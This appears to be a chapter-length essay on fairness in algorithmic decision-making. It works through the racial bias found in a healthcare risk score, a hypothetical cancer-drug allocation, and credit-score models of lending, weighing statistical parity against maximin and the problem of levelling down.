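*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a real case of rationing. American health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Because the programmes are expensive, they use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, health systems apply such software to about 200 million people a year.

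The researchers obtained the scores that one widely used program had given to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. The researchers linked the scores to patients' diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims from the following year, so that they could compare the scores with both the patients' health and their costs.

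The software's makers had trained it to predict a patient's medical costs, assuming that costs reflect needs, and it did not use race as an input. Its scores predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate predictions of cost made Black patients look healthier than they were. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

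Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending. Poorer patients may find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work. Black patients also trust the health system less, and studies have found that doctors perceive them differently. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) likewise attributes the difference to systemic disparities in access to care and quality of care. Much of this is injustice, and it entered the scores through measurement bias.

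To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a corrected selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. They also trained three new models on the hospital's data to predict total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of active chronic conditions. The table compares the results with the Black share of the whole sample, which is what parity would give.

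| Method of selection | Black share of those selected |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 11.9% |
| New model predicting total costs | 14.1% |
| Original program, automatic identification | 17.7% |
| New model predicting avoidable costs | 21.0% |
| New model predicting chronic conditions | 26.7% |
| Original program after the simulated correction | 46.5% |

Even the biased program selected Black patients at a higher rate than statistical parity would require. If it identified 3% of the sample, it selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients. An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule of thumb would have concluded that it disadvantaged white patients. After the simulated correction, the rates would have been about 12% for Black patients and 2% for white patients.

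On average, the Black patients in the sample were nearly three years younger than the white patients but had 1.9 active chronic conditions, compared with 1.2. If the groups have equal potential for health and injustice explains the gap, the injustice rule requires the hospital to select the same share of each group. That would have given Black patients fewer places than they got under the program that discriminated against them.

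A working program probably couldn't reach 46.5%, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a hospital doesn't know in advance. The 26.7% is a better guide to what a program could achieve by predicting illness without using race. Doctors' judgement made little difference to the share of Black patients, which was 19.2% among those who enrolled and would have been 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random from among people with similar scores.

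The white patients who would lose places under a correction have a claim to them, unlike anyone in the pollution case. If places should go to the sickest, their claim is weaker than that of the patients who would replace them. Giving priority to the sickest depends on the assumption, which Obermeyer and colleagues identify in the health systems' approach, that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. If some very sick patients gained little from extra nursing, the sickest would not always have the strongest claim.

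Predicting costs also made some sense for an institution that partly wanted to save money. A review of the ten most widely used prediction programs evaluated them all by how well they predicted costs. But a patient's utility depends on their illness and on how much the care programme can help.

### What later work found

Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, found the same kind of bias in a nationally representative American survey. Models they trained on the survey data to predict high spending inherited the bias. Simple adjustments made the Black and white patients in the top tenth of scores more similar in health.

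The company that made the original program repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried training the program to predict a combination of health and costs, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025) write in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* that revising the program successfully addressed the disparity. The 2019 results support a more modest conclusion, since part of the excess remained and the company had not yet put the change into use.

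A hospital may have no good measure of health to use instead of costs. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) revisits the care programme to test whether giving the model less information helps. It compares a model that predicts future costs from everything known about a patient with one that uses only the patient's current health, not past costs or demographic details. It concludes that when only a flawed stand-in like cost is available, leaving out some predictors can make a tool both more accurate about need and more equitable.

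*Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes later advice from Obermeyer and colleagues that a program which predicts the right outcome may do so better if it knows a patient's race and postcode. A hospital that has only billing records may therefore choose patients better with fewer inputs, while one with good records of illness may need more.

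## A cancer drug whose side effects fall more often on the minority group

The clinic in the pollution case could tell which children would fall ill, but doctors usually know only a patient's chances. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital in that position. Its innovative cancer drug helps some patients but gives others side effects that need further treatment. Together, the side effects and the further treatment make the patient's next year worse than the cancer alone would have.

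In the revised version, printed in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, every patient is expected to die within a year with or without the drug, though the drug can make that year better. The developers tested the drug on an unrepresentative group, so minority patients are much more likely to get the side effects. This could happen if the developers chose a dose that suited the people in their trials. Because both treatments are expensive, the hospital gives the drug only to patients with a better than 50% chance of avoiding side effects. It therefore treats a smaller share of the minority.

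One could argue that all the patients deserve the drug equally, so both groups should have the same chance of getting it. The injustice rule also seems to support parity. If the groups would have responded alike to a drug that researchers had tested on both, then leaving the minority out of the trials made equal groups unequal. Unlike the pollution that raised group b's treatment rate, this injustice lowers the minority's, so even someone who applied the rule only where injustice had lowered a group's acceptance rate would have to enforce parity.

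### The break-even chance

Baumann and colleagues measure utility in disability-adjusted life years. One such year is the loss of a year in full health, whether through illness or early death. They assign these values to the patient's remaining year:

| Result for the patient | Utility |
|---|---|
| Drug, no side effects | 0 |
| No drug | −0.4 |
| Drug, side effects | −0.8 |

If p is a patient's chance of avoiding side effects, their expected utility with the drug is

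p × 0 + (1 − p) × (−0.8)

This is better than −0.4 only if p is above 0.5. More generally,

break-even chance = 1 − (burden of the cancer ÷ burden of the side effects)

A patient with a 0.7 chance loses 0.24 healthy years on average with the drug and 0.4 without it, a gain of 0.16. A patient with a 0.3 chance loses 0.56 with the drug, which is 0.16 worse than going without. The hospital chose its threshold of 0.5 to save money, but 0.5 is also the point below which the drug leaves patients worse off on average. The hospital's rule therefore already offers the drug to exactly those patients who can expect to benefit.

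### A hundred patients in each group

Suppose each group has 100 patients. In the majority, 60 have a 0.7 chance of avoiding side effects and 40 have a 0.3 chance. In the minority, 30 have a 0.7 chance and 70 have a 0.3 chance. The table compares the hospital's rule with three ways of reaching parity, assuming the hospital always treats the patients with the best chances first.

| Patients treated (majority, minority) | Healthy years the majority loses | Healthy years the minority loses | Difference |
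|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 30 (hospital's rule) | 30.4 | 35.2 | 4.8 |
| 45 and 45 | 32.8 | 37.6 | 4.8 |
| 30 and 30 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 0 |
| 60 and 60 | 30.4 | 40.0 | 9.6 |

If the hospital treats 45 patients in each group, it withholds the drug from 15 majority patients who would probably benefit and gives it to 15 minority patients whom it will probably harm. Each group loses 2.4 healthy years, so equalizing the treatment rates leaves the difference between the groups' averages unchanged.

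Treating 60 in each group doubles the difference, and the whole increase comes from harm to the minority. Treating 30 in each removes the difference, but only because the majority loses 4.8 healthy years, while the minority gains nothing.

### When the side effects are mild

Suppose the side effects make a patient lose 0.2 healthy years instead of 0.8. The drug is now better than no drug for everyone, since even a patient certain to get the side effects loses less than the 0.4 healthy years they would lose to the cancer. If the hospital keeps its threshold of 0.5 because the follow-up treatment is expensive, it turns away 40 majority patients and 70 minority patients who would benefit.

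| Patients treated (majority, minority) | Healthy years the majority loses | Healthy years the minority loses |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 30 (hospital's rule) | 19.6 | 29.8 |
| 45 and 45 | 24.7 | 25.9 |

Under parity, the minority now gains 3.9 healthy years and the majority loses 5.1. The total falls slightly because the patients who gain the drug have worse chances than those who lose it, but the difference between the groups nearly disappears.

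The two versions have the same cause of inequality and the same treatment rates, and differ only in how severe the side effects are. For a patient with a 0.3 chance of avoiding side effects, the drug changes from harmful to helpful when the burden of those effects falls below about 0.57. The injustice rule doesn't take side effects into account, so it requires parity whether the drug would help or harm that patient.

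Parity can help the minority in this example only if the hospital's threshold is stricter than the patients' own interests justify. If an institution turns away people who would benefit, it is reasonable to demand that it accept more of them. But accepting more people makes things worse if acceptance would harm everyone the institution turns away.

### Four choices behind a fairness standard

Baumann and colleagues use the example to introduce a general framework. They argue that anyone who adopts a standard of fairness between groups makes four moral choices, often without noticing:

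- **Utility.** How good or bad is each possible result for the person concerned?
- **Groups.** Which groups should be compared? Baumann and colleagues require that membership plausibly have at least a weak causal influence on the prediction or the outcome, so that nobody tests for fairness between groups that differ by coincidence.
- **Claims.** Who has an equal claim to benefit? Need, merit or desert might justify differences between people.
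- **Pattern.** What makes a distribution just? It might be equality, or something else.

Baumann and colleagues prove that statistical parity corresponds to one combination of answers. The positive decision is worth the same to everyone who receives it, whatever happens next and whichever group they belong to. Everyone has an equal claim, and the just pattern is equality. For the cancer drug, they keep parity's answers about groups and claims, but they use the utilities above and replace equality with maximin, the rule of making the worst-off group as well off as possible.

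Other common standards, such as equality of opportunity, fit the same framework. Among patients who would avoid the side effects, equality of opportunity requires the hospital to treat the same share in each group. In effect, it gives a claim only to those patients. Under the hospital's rule, 42 of the 54 such patients in the majority get the drug, but only 21 of the 42 in the minority. Because the hospital can't tell them apart from others with the same chances, it would have to treat about 39 more minority patients, each with a 0.3 chance of avoiding the side effects, to bring the minority's share up to the majority's. The minority would lose about 6.2 healthy years, more than under any of the three versions of parity.

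### Maximin and levelling down

Rawls defended a form of maximin for the basic institutions of society. He imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing what position they would occupy. Baumann and colleagues think maximin suits medicine because avoiding risks is reasonable when health is at stake.

With severe side effects, the minority does best when the hospital treats only the 30 minority patients who have good chances, so maximin rules out treating 45 or 60. With mild side effects, maximin requires treating more minority patients than parity does. If the hospital can afford 90 courses of the drug, it should treat 47 minority patients and 43 majority patients, so that each group loses 25.4 healthy years.

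The framework thereby avoids one form of the levelling-down objection, discussed by philosophers such as Derek Parfit. According to this objection, equality has no value if the only way to reach it is to make some people worse off and nobody better off. Treating 30 patients in each group is a clear case of levelling down. Baumann and colleagues also use the term for parity that harms both groups, but treating 45 in each is arguably worse, since it doesn't even make the groups' health more equal.

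Maximin alone doesn't block every case of levelling down. Under the hospital's rule, the minority loses 35.2 healthy years. If the hospital treated only 30 majority patients, both groups would lose 35.2. The worst-off group does equally well in both cases, so maximin permits either rule. To prefer the hospital's rule, one must add that when two rules are equally good for the worst-off group, the one that is better for the other group is preferable. Prioritarianism, another of the patterns that Baumann and colleagues discuss, has this consequence because it adds up the two groups' utilities, giving extra weight to the worse-off one, so a gain for the majority still counts.

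Another standard, sufficientarianism, requires only that every group reach a minimum level. If the hospital must keep each group's average loss below 0.36 healthy years per patient, its own rule passes and treating 45 in each group fails. But the result depends on the limit. At 0.33, no rule could pass, because the minority loses at least 0.352 however the hospital chooses.

An egalitarian can accept much of this. Hertweck and colleagues note that philosophers such as Larry Temkin and G. A. Cohen defend equality as an account of what justice is, before anyone weighs it against other values. On that view, treating 30 patients in each group would be more just in one respect but still wrong overall, because the majority's health would outweigh the hospital's reason to treat the groups equally.

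Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is common in practice. Most researchers in fair machine learning define fairness as a smaller gap between groups, with as little loss of accuracy as possible. A gap can shrink because the worse-off group gains or because the better-off group loses, and measuring only the gap doesn't show which happened. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling down in computer vision*, had already found that the fairness methods they tested in image recognition narrowed gaps by making programs less accurate for every group, especially the groups for which the programs had worked best.

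Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up" instead. If low rates of selection or of correct detection harm people, a regulator can require a minimum rate for every group and leave the better-off groups' rates unchanged. In the cancer example, a minimum would help the minority only if it applied to something that benefits them. Suppose the hospital had to treat at least 45 patients in each group. It could keep treating 60 majority patients, so nobody in the majority would lose, but the minority would still lose 2.4 healthy years because 15 more of its members would get a drug that is bad for them.

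### Groups and the people in them

In 2024, three of the four people who wrote the 2023 paper criticised turning a theory of justice for individuals into a rule about group averages. Hertweck and colleagues give the example of a group that does well on average but includes the worst-off people. A decision-maker who looks only for the group with the lowest average will overlook them. Similarly, under the hospital's rule in the cancer example, about 18 majority patients and 9 minority patients will suffer the side effects, the worst result anyone can have. Yet a decision-maker who applies maximin between groups would focus on the minority.

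If maximin is applied to individuals, the hospital can guarantee that nobody suffers the side effects only by treating nobody, which would deny a good year to the 63 patients whom the drug would have helped. Hertweck and colleagues suggest looking at the worst-off 5% of people, so that a single unlucky person doesn't decide everything. But 27 of the 200 patients would get the side effects, far more than 5%, so maximin would still rule out treating anyone. A patient with a 0.7 chance of benefiting could reasonably object. Maximin is more plausible here when applied to patients' prospects before treatment than to how things turn out.

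Hertweck and colleagues would use group criteria only to check whether departures from the ideal fall more heavily on one group, not to measure how large those departures are. In one of their examples, a teacher gives a C to every member of a small group who deserved a B, and grades everyone else correctly. The grades are close to ideal overall, but comparing the groups' averages would reveal the problem because the errors all fall on one group. In another example, a bank clerk decides loans by tossing a coin. These decisions are far from ideal, but comparing averages would not reveal the problem because the errors fall on both groups alike.

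Suppose the ideal is that each cancer patient gets whichever treatment turns out best for them. Under the hospital's rule, the expected numbers are:

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Would have benefited but didn't get the drug | 12 | 21 |
| Got the drug and suffered side effects | 18 | 9 |
| Healthy years lost through these mistakes | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Healthy years lost even with perfect prediction | 18.4 | 23.2 |

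The hospital makes 30 mistakes in each group, and each mistake means a loss of 0.4 healthy years, so on this test the hospital spreads its mistakes evenly. The whole difference of 4.8 healthy years between the groups comes from the drug, which suits fewer minority patients. The injustice is in the trials, and changing whom the hospital treats can't undo it.

The result assumes that the hospital predicts side effects equally well in both groups, which is optimistic. Trials with few minority patients would probably also make it harder to tell which of them will get side effects. If the hospital couldn't tell them apart at all, it would have to assign each of them the group's average chance of side effects, 0.42, and would treat none of them. The minority would then lose 40 healthy years instead of 35.2. Equal treatment rates would not help, because a randomly chosen minority patient does slightly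 worse with the drug than without it. Better data would recover the 4.8 healthy years, and a new trial might even lead to a safer dose.

Baumann and colleagues consider the suggestion that one should always collect better data rather than make a group worse off. They reply that better data would still reflect social inequalities, so equality and people's welfare may still sometimes conflict.

### Rules that forbid harm

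Some recent work also requires that no group be made worse off. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) defines a program as fair without harm only if its average error in every group is no higher than that of an ordinary program trained purely for accuracy. The researchers compared a range of methods for reducing bias on seven sets of images, two of which showed skin conditions. Many of the methods didn't reliably beat an ordinary program with carefully chosen training settings. One method that did beat it combined several ways of altering the training images to make them more varied, and it narrowed the gaps between groups without reducing accuracy.

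In *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025) start from two principles of medical ethics, doing what is best for patients and doing no harm. They allow each group a separate model if it is at least as accurate for that group's members as a single model for everyone and as any other group's model. These conditions concern each group's average, so some members might still do better under another model. Their method finds its own groups in the data because hospitals often have to remove details such as race from the records they share.

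Both sets of conditions concern errors in prediction. If a no-harm condition were applied to the patients' health instead, with the hospital's rule as the starting point, it would reject all three versions of parity when the side effects are severe. When they are mild, the condition is less attractive. If the hospital has only 90 courses of the drug, the condition forbids moving any to minority patients, because each transfer makes the majority worse off. The minority would have to bear the results of the trials so that the majority could keep an advantage it owes partly to those trials. If the hospital could buy 30 more courses, it could treat 60 patients in each group, and the minority would gain 7.8 healthy years with no loss to anyone. A no-harm condition is therefore a good safeguard against pointless losses, but it takes the existing distribution for granted, and people who argue from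 past injustice dispute that distribution.

Harm can also come from the way companies respond to a fairness requirement. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) studies a mathematical model prompted by a 2024 US rule that bars healthcare providers receiving federal funds from discriminating through clinical algorithms. In the model, a company builds a tool that recommends treatments for two groups of patients. Accuracy costs more to improve for the disadvantaged group because good data are scarcer. A physician decides whether to consult the tool for each patient. Each use costs the patient something and brings the physician some income.

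If a regulator requires the tool to be equally accurate for both groups, the company complies mainly by cutting accuracy for the advantaged group, and raises it only a little for the disadvantaged group. Because the tool is now somewhat better for disadvantaged patients, the physician uses it for more of them, including some for whom the improvement is worth less than the cost. When the company earns a moderate fee per use and the physician's legal liability is small, both groups can end up worse off. With a higher fee, the disadvantaged group gains and the advantaged group loses, and with a lower fee the reverse happens.

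The harm to disadvantaged patients depends on the physician's income from using the tool. Luan and colleagues find that if using it damaged her reputation enough to outweigh the payment, the requirement would make disadvantaged patients better off. Their model shows that such a requirement can backfire, but doesn't estimate how often. *'Un'Fair Machine Learning Algorithms* (Fu and colleagues, 2022) similarly finds that firms may respond to rules requiring equal impact by investing less in learning about the people they judge, which can leave everyone worse off, including the group the rule was meant to protect.

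### Who should put a number on the side effects

Baumann and colleagues' conclusions about the cancer drug all depend on the numbers 0.4 and 0.8. They concede that utilities are hard to define in practice and leave open how to measure them. Their own example illustrates the difficulty. In the 2023 version, the drug cures the cancer, but the utilities are the same as in the revised version. If an untreated patient dies after a year and a cured one lives for another ten, the untreated patient loses more than ten healthy years, which is far worse than a year of bad side effects. Every patient should then get the drug, and treating more minority patients would help the minority. The revised version avoids this problem by assuming that the drug doesn't lengthen anyone's life.

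The side effects also matter more to some patients than to others. Someone who considers them only slightly worse than the cancer, at 0.5, has a break-even chance of 0.2, so she should want the drug even with a 0.3 chance of avoiding them. Another patient with the same chance might refuse it because she wants to be well enough to travel in the spring. Baumann and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that the same resources don't give everyone the same ability to live as they wish. A patient who has help at home may cope better with the side effects than one who lives alone.

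This suggests that the patient should decide where possible. The hospital can explain the chances, and patients can weigh the possible outcomes for themselves, much as the families in the pollution case could judge by their test results. In Paulus and Kent's terms, the decision is non-polar as long as doctor and patient both want an accurate prediction. The hospital should then check that it offers the drug to both groups on the same terms, not that both accept it equally often. This check is incomplete, because a group with reason to distrust doctors may refuse a treatment that would help its members.

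Patients can't settle the matter alone when the hospital pays. If the hospital can't afford the drug for everyone who wants it, it has to compare one person's gain with another's, using numbers that apply to all of them. It also has an interest in the result. To save money, it could rate the side effects at 0.8 when most patients would rate them at 0.5, and then present its refusals as protection for the minority. For the 70 of the 100 minority patients who have a 0.3 chance, that change would make the drug worth refusing rather than worth having. The ratings should therefore come from people who have lived with the cancer or the side effects, including members of the minority, and the hospital should publish them so that others can challenge them.

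## Lending: when more loans lower a disadvantaged group's credit scores

The harm from a bad loan usually takes longer to appear than the harm from the wrong drug. A borrower may be glad to get the money and find out only a year later that she can't repay it.

As Binns's example of women with worse repayment records than men showed earlier, a bank can't tell from its files why two groups differ. Clerks may have been more lenient with men, or single parents, who are more often women, may have had unpredictable expenses. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns treats both causes as effects of unjust social structures and matches such cases with statistical parity. If the bank found instead that the gap came from personal choices, he would match it with a standard under which a score means the same for women and men. He drew on German credit records in which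 women were 11 percentage points less likely than men to have a good rating. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), by contrast, found no significant difference between the credit scores of the female and male borrowers it studied.

The injustice rule requires equal acceptance rates whichever explanation of the gap is correct. But if single parenthood accounts for the gap, more of the additional loans to women end in default, and a default makes it harder to get another loan.

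### How a loan changes a credit score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a model to work out when equal acceptance rates help a disadvantaged group and when they hurt it. A bank accepts or refuses each applicant on the basis of a credit score. Borrowers who repay gain points, borrowers who default lose points, and the scores of people the bank refuses stay the same. For each group, the average change in score is

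average change = sum over all scores of (share of the group with that score × probability that the bank lends at that score × expected change after a loan)

The expected change depends on the borrower's chance of repaying, p. In their experiment, Liu and colleagues assumed that repaying adds 75 points and defaulting removes 150, which gives

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

A loan raises a borrower's score on average only if p, the chance of repayment, is above two thirds. If the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, its expected profit is p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, which is positive only if p is above 0.8. A bank that cares only about profit will therefore refuse everyone whose chance of repaying is between two thirds and 0.8, even though a loan would raise their scores on average.

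Liu and colleagues assume that banks are generally stricter about lending than is best for borrowers, because a bank can lose the whole loan but earns only the interest. They prove that under this assumption, a bank that maximises profit never lowers a group's average score. The assumption would fail for a lender that makes money even when its borrowers default, for example by charging high upfront fees.

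### The outcome curve

Suppose group b has 100 members in five sets of 20, each set with a different chance of repaying, and the bank lends first to those most likely to repay.

| Loans to group b | Chance of repaying for the last 20 borrowers | Expected change for each of them | Average change across the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40 | 0.75 | +18.75 | +14.25 |
| 60 | 0.6 | −15 | +11.25 |
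| 80 | 0.4 | −60 | −0.75 |
| 100 | 0.2 | −105 | −21.75 |

Plotting the last column against the share of the group that gets a loan gives what Liu and colleagues call the outcome curve. It rises as long as the new borrowers have a better than two-thirds chance of repaying, then falls.

"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" distinguishes two kinds of harm. A lending rule causes active harm if the group's average score falls, and relative harm if the group does worse than it would have under a bank that sought only profit. In this example, the profit-seeking bank makes 20 loans. Relative harm begins with the 62nd loan and active harm with the 79th.

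A group can gain on average while some of its members lose. At 60 loans the group does slightly better than under the profit-seeking bank, but each of the last 20 borrowers can expect to lose 15 points. Those borrowers have a moral claim against the rule, even though it helps their group.

### How far parity pushes the bank

If the bank has to accept both groups at the same rate, it will choose the rate that brings in the most total profit. Suppose 80 of every 100 people in group a have a 0.95 chance of repaying and the rest have a 0.5 chance. The bank wants to lend to all 80, because each of these loans earns 0.75 on average. To do so under parity, it must also lend to 80% of group b, and it loses money on most of those loans. It will keep raising the common rate as long as the next loans to group a earn more than the matching loans to group b lose. The rate therefore depends on how large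 group b is.

| Group b's share of the population | Acceptance rate | Average change in group b | Average change in group a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any share, without parity | 20% in b, 80% in a | +10.5 | +51 |
| One half, with parity | 40% in both | +14.25 | +25.5 |
| One third, with parity | 60% in both | +11.25 | +38.25 |
| One tenth, with parity | 80% in both | −0.75 | +51 |

If the groups are the same size, parity leads the bank to lend to group b at the rate that raises its scores most, but halves group a's gain. If group b is a tenth of the population, the bank loses little on group b compared with its profits from group a, so it applies group a's lending rate to group b, and group b's scores fall.

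Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, parity causes active harm when the disadvantaged group is a small enough part of the population and lending to it at the other group's usual rate would lower its average score. They also prove that in other cases parity makes the group better off than profit-seeking would. The group's size and outcome curve have nothing to do with whether injustice caused the gap, so the injustice rule gives the same answer in every row of the table.

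Equality of opportunity, which requires the bank to accept the same share of the people in each group who would repay, can also increase lending so much that a disadvantaged group's scores fall. Liu and colleagues found settings in which parity harms the disadvantaged group and equality of opportunity helps it, and others in which the reverse is true. If the two groups' scores follow the same pattern but one group's are uniformly lower, equality of opportunity is safer than parity. But it can make the bank lend less to a disadvantaged group than it would if it only sought profit. This can happen when the group is very unequal internally and the bank was already accepting most of its few members who were likely to repay. Parity never reduces lending to a group that the bank would otherwise accept at a lower rate.

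### When the bank underestimates people

Liu and colleagues prove that if measurement bias leads a bank to systematically underestimate a group's scores, the bank lends to fewer of the group's members than it would with accurate information, whether or not it applies parity. The group is then further to the left on its true outcome curve, so additional loans have more room to help.

In the example, suppose the bank's files are right about the top 20 people in group b but understate everyone else's chance of repaying by 0.1. Lending to 80% of the group then raises its average score by 12.75 points instead of lowering it by 0.75. The group would gain only 10.5 points if the bank made just the 20 loans that look profitable in its files.

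In Binns's first explanation, clerks overlooked men's late payments. If those payments were harmless, the bank has been marking women down for lapses that don't predict default, and parity is likely to help women. If the late payments were early signs of trouble, the men's records make them look like safer borrowers than they are, and the bank would repeat its mistake with women by matching their acceptance rate to men's.

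### Aiming at the improvement itself

Liu and colleagues propose that the bank instead choose the lending rate that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. The best policy is still to lend to everyone above a cut-off. The bank lowers the cut-off until the group's average gain peaks or the lost profit reaches the limit.

Group b's curve peaks at 40 loans. The bank earns 10 on the first 20 loans and loses 5 on the next 20, so it can make all 40 if it is willing to give up 5, or 30 if it will give up only 2.5. Neither result depends on group a's acceptance rate or on the groups' relative sizes.

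The bank can do this only if it can predict what a loan will do to a borrower, which is hard for people it has always turned away. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* addresses this problem, which arises because lenders never see whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. This alternative would help the people between the two break-even points, with whom a profit-seeking bank has the least experience. A bank could start with small loans to some of them, though a few would default while it was learning.

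### The simulation with 2003 credit scores

To see whether parity would cause harm with realistic data, Liu and colleagues used a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which ran from 300 to 850. They compared Black people, set at 18% of the population, with non-Hispanic white people, set at 82%. They counted a person as having defaulted if, in the following 18 to 24 months, the person went at least 90 days without paying a debt on at least one account. From these records they estimated each group's chance of repayment at each score, then simulated a bank's loans under three rules.

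| | Bank loses 4 times its profit on a default | Bank loses 10 times its profit on a default |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | Black average score rises | No active harm |
| Equality of opportunity | Black average score rises by a similar amount | No active harm |
| Statistical parity | Black average score falls | No active harm |

Parity did less damage when defaults cost the bank more. A bank that loses ten times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs about a 91% chance of repayment to break even. It therefore lends cautiously to white applicants too, and lending to Black applicants at the same rate doesn't reach as far down their scores. For the white group, the bank's profits varied with the lending rate in much the same way under all three rules, and the fairness rules mainly reduced those profits.

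This experiment uses real scores and defaults, but it simulates the loans and assumes the score changes of 75 and 150 points. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses the same kind of credit data but assumes that a borrower's score rises by one class for repayment and falls by one for default. A loan then raises a borrower's score on average if the chance of repaying is above one half, so parity could increase lending much more before it caused harm. The paper also reports that almost half of the Black people in the data were in the two lowest score classes, while white people were spread almost evenly across all classes. Under either assumption, a bank that accepted Black applicants at the same high rate as white applicants would soon be lending to people with a poor chance of repaying.

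### What the model leaves out

The model covers a single round of lending. Liu and colleagues defend this by arguing that designers usually review a lending system after a while, and that over longer periods the wider economy may matter more than the bank's choices.

Refusal also does no harm in the model. The researchers acknowledge that a refused application can lower a real credit score, but they consider the effect small compared with that of a default. Refusal can do harm in other ways, for instance by sending someone to a more expensive lender. The researchers show how to include such harm in the model, and including it favours more lending. If refusal were as harmful as losing 30 points, a loan would be better for anyone with a chance of repaying above 0.53, instead of 0.67, including the 20 people in group b with a 0.6 chance.

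A credit score is also a poor measure of what a loan is worth to the borrower. Someone who borrows to repair the car she drives to work may be better off even if she later defaults and her score drops. Another borrower may lose her house, which is much worse than a lower score. Liu and colleagues say that many of their results still hold if they replace the score with any measure of well-being, but a bank's files don't contain such a measure. Applicants know more than the bank about why they need the money, which is a reason to let them decide, just as patients may choose a risky treatment. That reason is weaker for loans, because an applicant may reasonably take the bank's approval as a sign that she can afford the loan.

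### Beyond a single round of lending

Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, followed two groups over many rounds and counted refusal as a harm. In their model, a group's average chance of repaying changes from one round to the next as follows:

next average = (β × share accepted × average chance of those accepted) + (ν × share refused)

Here β is a number of at most 1 that reflects the damage done by defaults, and ν is the level people drift towards when they can't get credit. If the lender maximises its returns from each group separately, the groups can move further apart, because the better-off group gets more loans and improves while the worse-off group gets fewer and declines. Under any of the equal-treatment rules studied, including parity, the groups end up with the same average.

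That is the strongest support for parity in this literature, but the average both groups reach may be bad. If the lender accepts everybody, parity holds perfectly, but if β is below 1, both groups' chances of repaying shrink towards zero. If it refuses everybody, both groups end up at ν. Such results are levelling down over time, so the fact that the groups end up equal isn't evidence that either gained.

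Williams and Kolter also found that if the lender misjudges the two groups by different amounts, parity almost never closes the gap between them. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that underestimation makes parity more useful, because they asked whether parity raises a group's scores in one round, which it can do without ever closing the gap.

*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) defines fairness as a limit on the difference between the groups' average scores, rather than between their acceptance rates. It concludes that the conflict between fairness and profit comes largely from looking only a short way ahead, and that a lender that first concentrates on raising people's scores gives up little profit in the long run.

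*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about a bank that applies the same cut-offs twice, first to the original population and then to the population as changed by its first loans. The bank can end up with higher profits if it relaxes its cut-off slightly. It expects to lose a little on a first loan to someone just below its break-even point. If she repays, her score rises and the next loan to her is profitable. If she defaults, her score falls and the bank refuses her next time, so it loses nothing more. In a test on American credit scores, the policies that gave fairness little or no weight did worse than a fairer one, for both the bank and the disadvantaged group.

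This depends on the definition of fairness. Under maximin, raising the weight on fairness never lowers any group's acceptance rate. Under parity, the bank may also cut lending to the better-off group, and the result holds only if the bank gains more from the disadvantaged group than it loses from those cuts.

The bank's gain is also no proof that borrowers gained. Valdrighi and colleagues measure a group's burden by its refusals, and they show that a bank which judges itself by the accuracy of its decisions can profit from defaults, because a person whose score has collapsed is easier to classify as a bad risk. They therefore check borrowers' scores separately. A loan lowers the borrower's expected score if the chance of repaying is below

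points lost on a default ÷ (points gained on repayment + points lost on a default)

If a borrower's credit score rises 75 points after repayment and falls 150 after default, a loan raises the expected score only when the probability of repayment is above two thirds. The bank breaks even at a probability of 0.8. If it lowers its cutoff slightly below 0.8, the added loans raise borrowers' scores on average, though the bank loses money on them. If it lowers the cutoff below two thirds, it also adds loans that lower borrowers' scores on average.

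*Simulating Eutopia* (2026) makes the strongest case for parity. Its simulations track who receives loans over a long period, because a lender can satisfy parity almost perfectly while lending repeatedly to the same wealthy members of each group. Lenders that pursued equal outcomes over time spread loans widely, whereas those that pursued equality of opportunity met that standard among a shrinking pool of applicants. The paper's claim that this "finally refutes" the delayed-impact result is too strong. Liu and colleagues showed that a bank that maximises profit subject to parity can harm a group, and this remains true. A lender that plans for equal outcomes over many rounds follows a different policy, closer to Liu and colleagues' proposal to aim directly at improvement.

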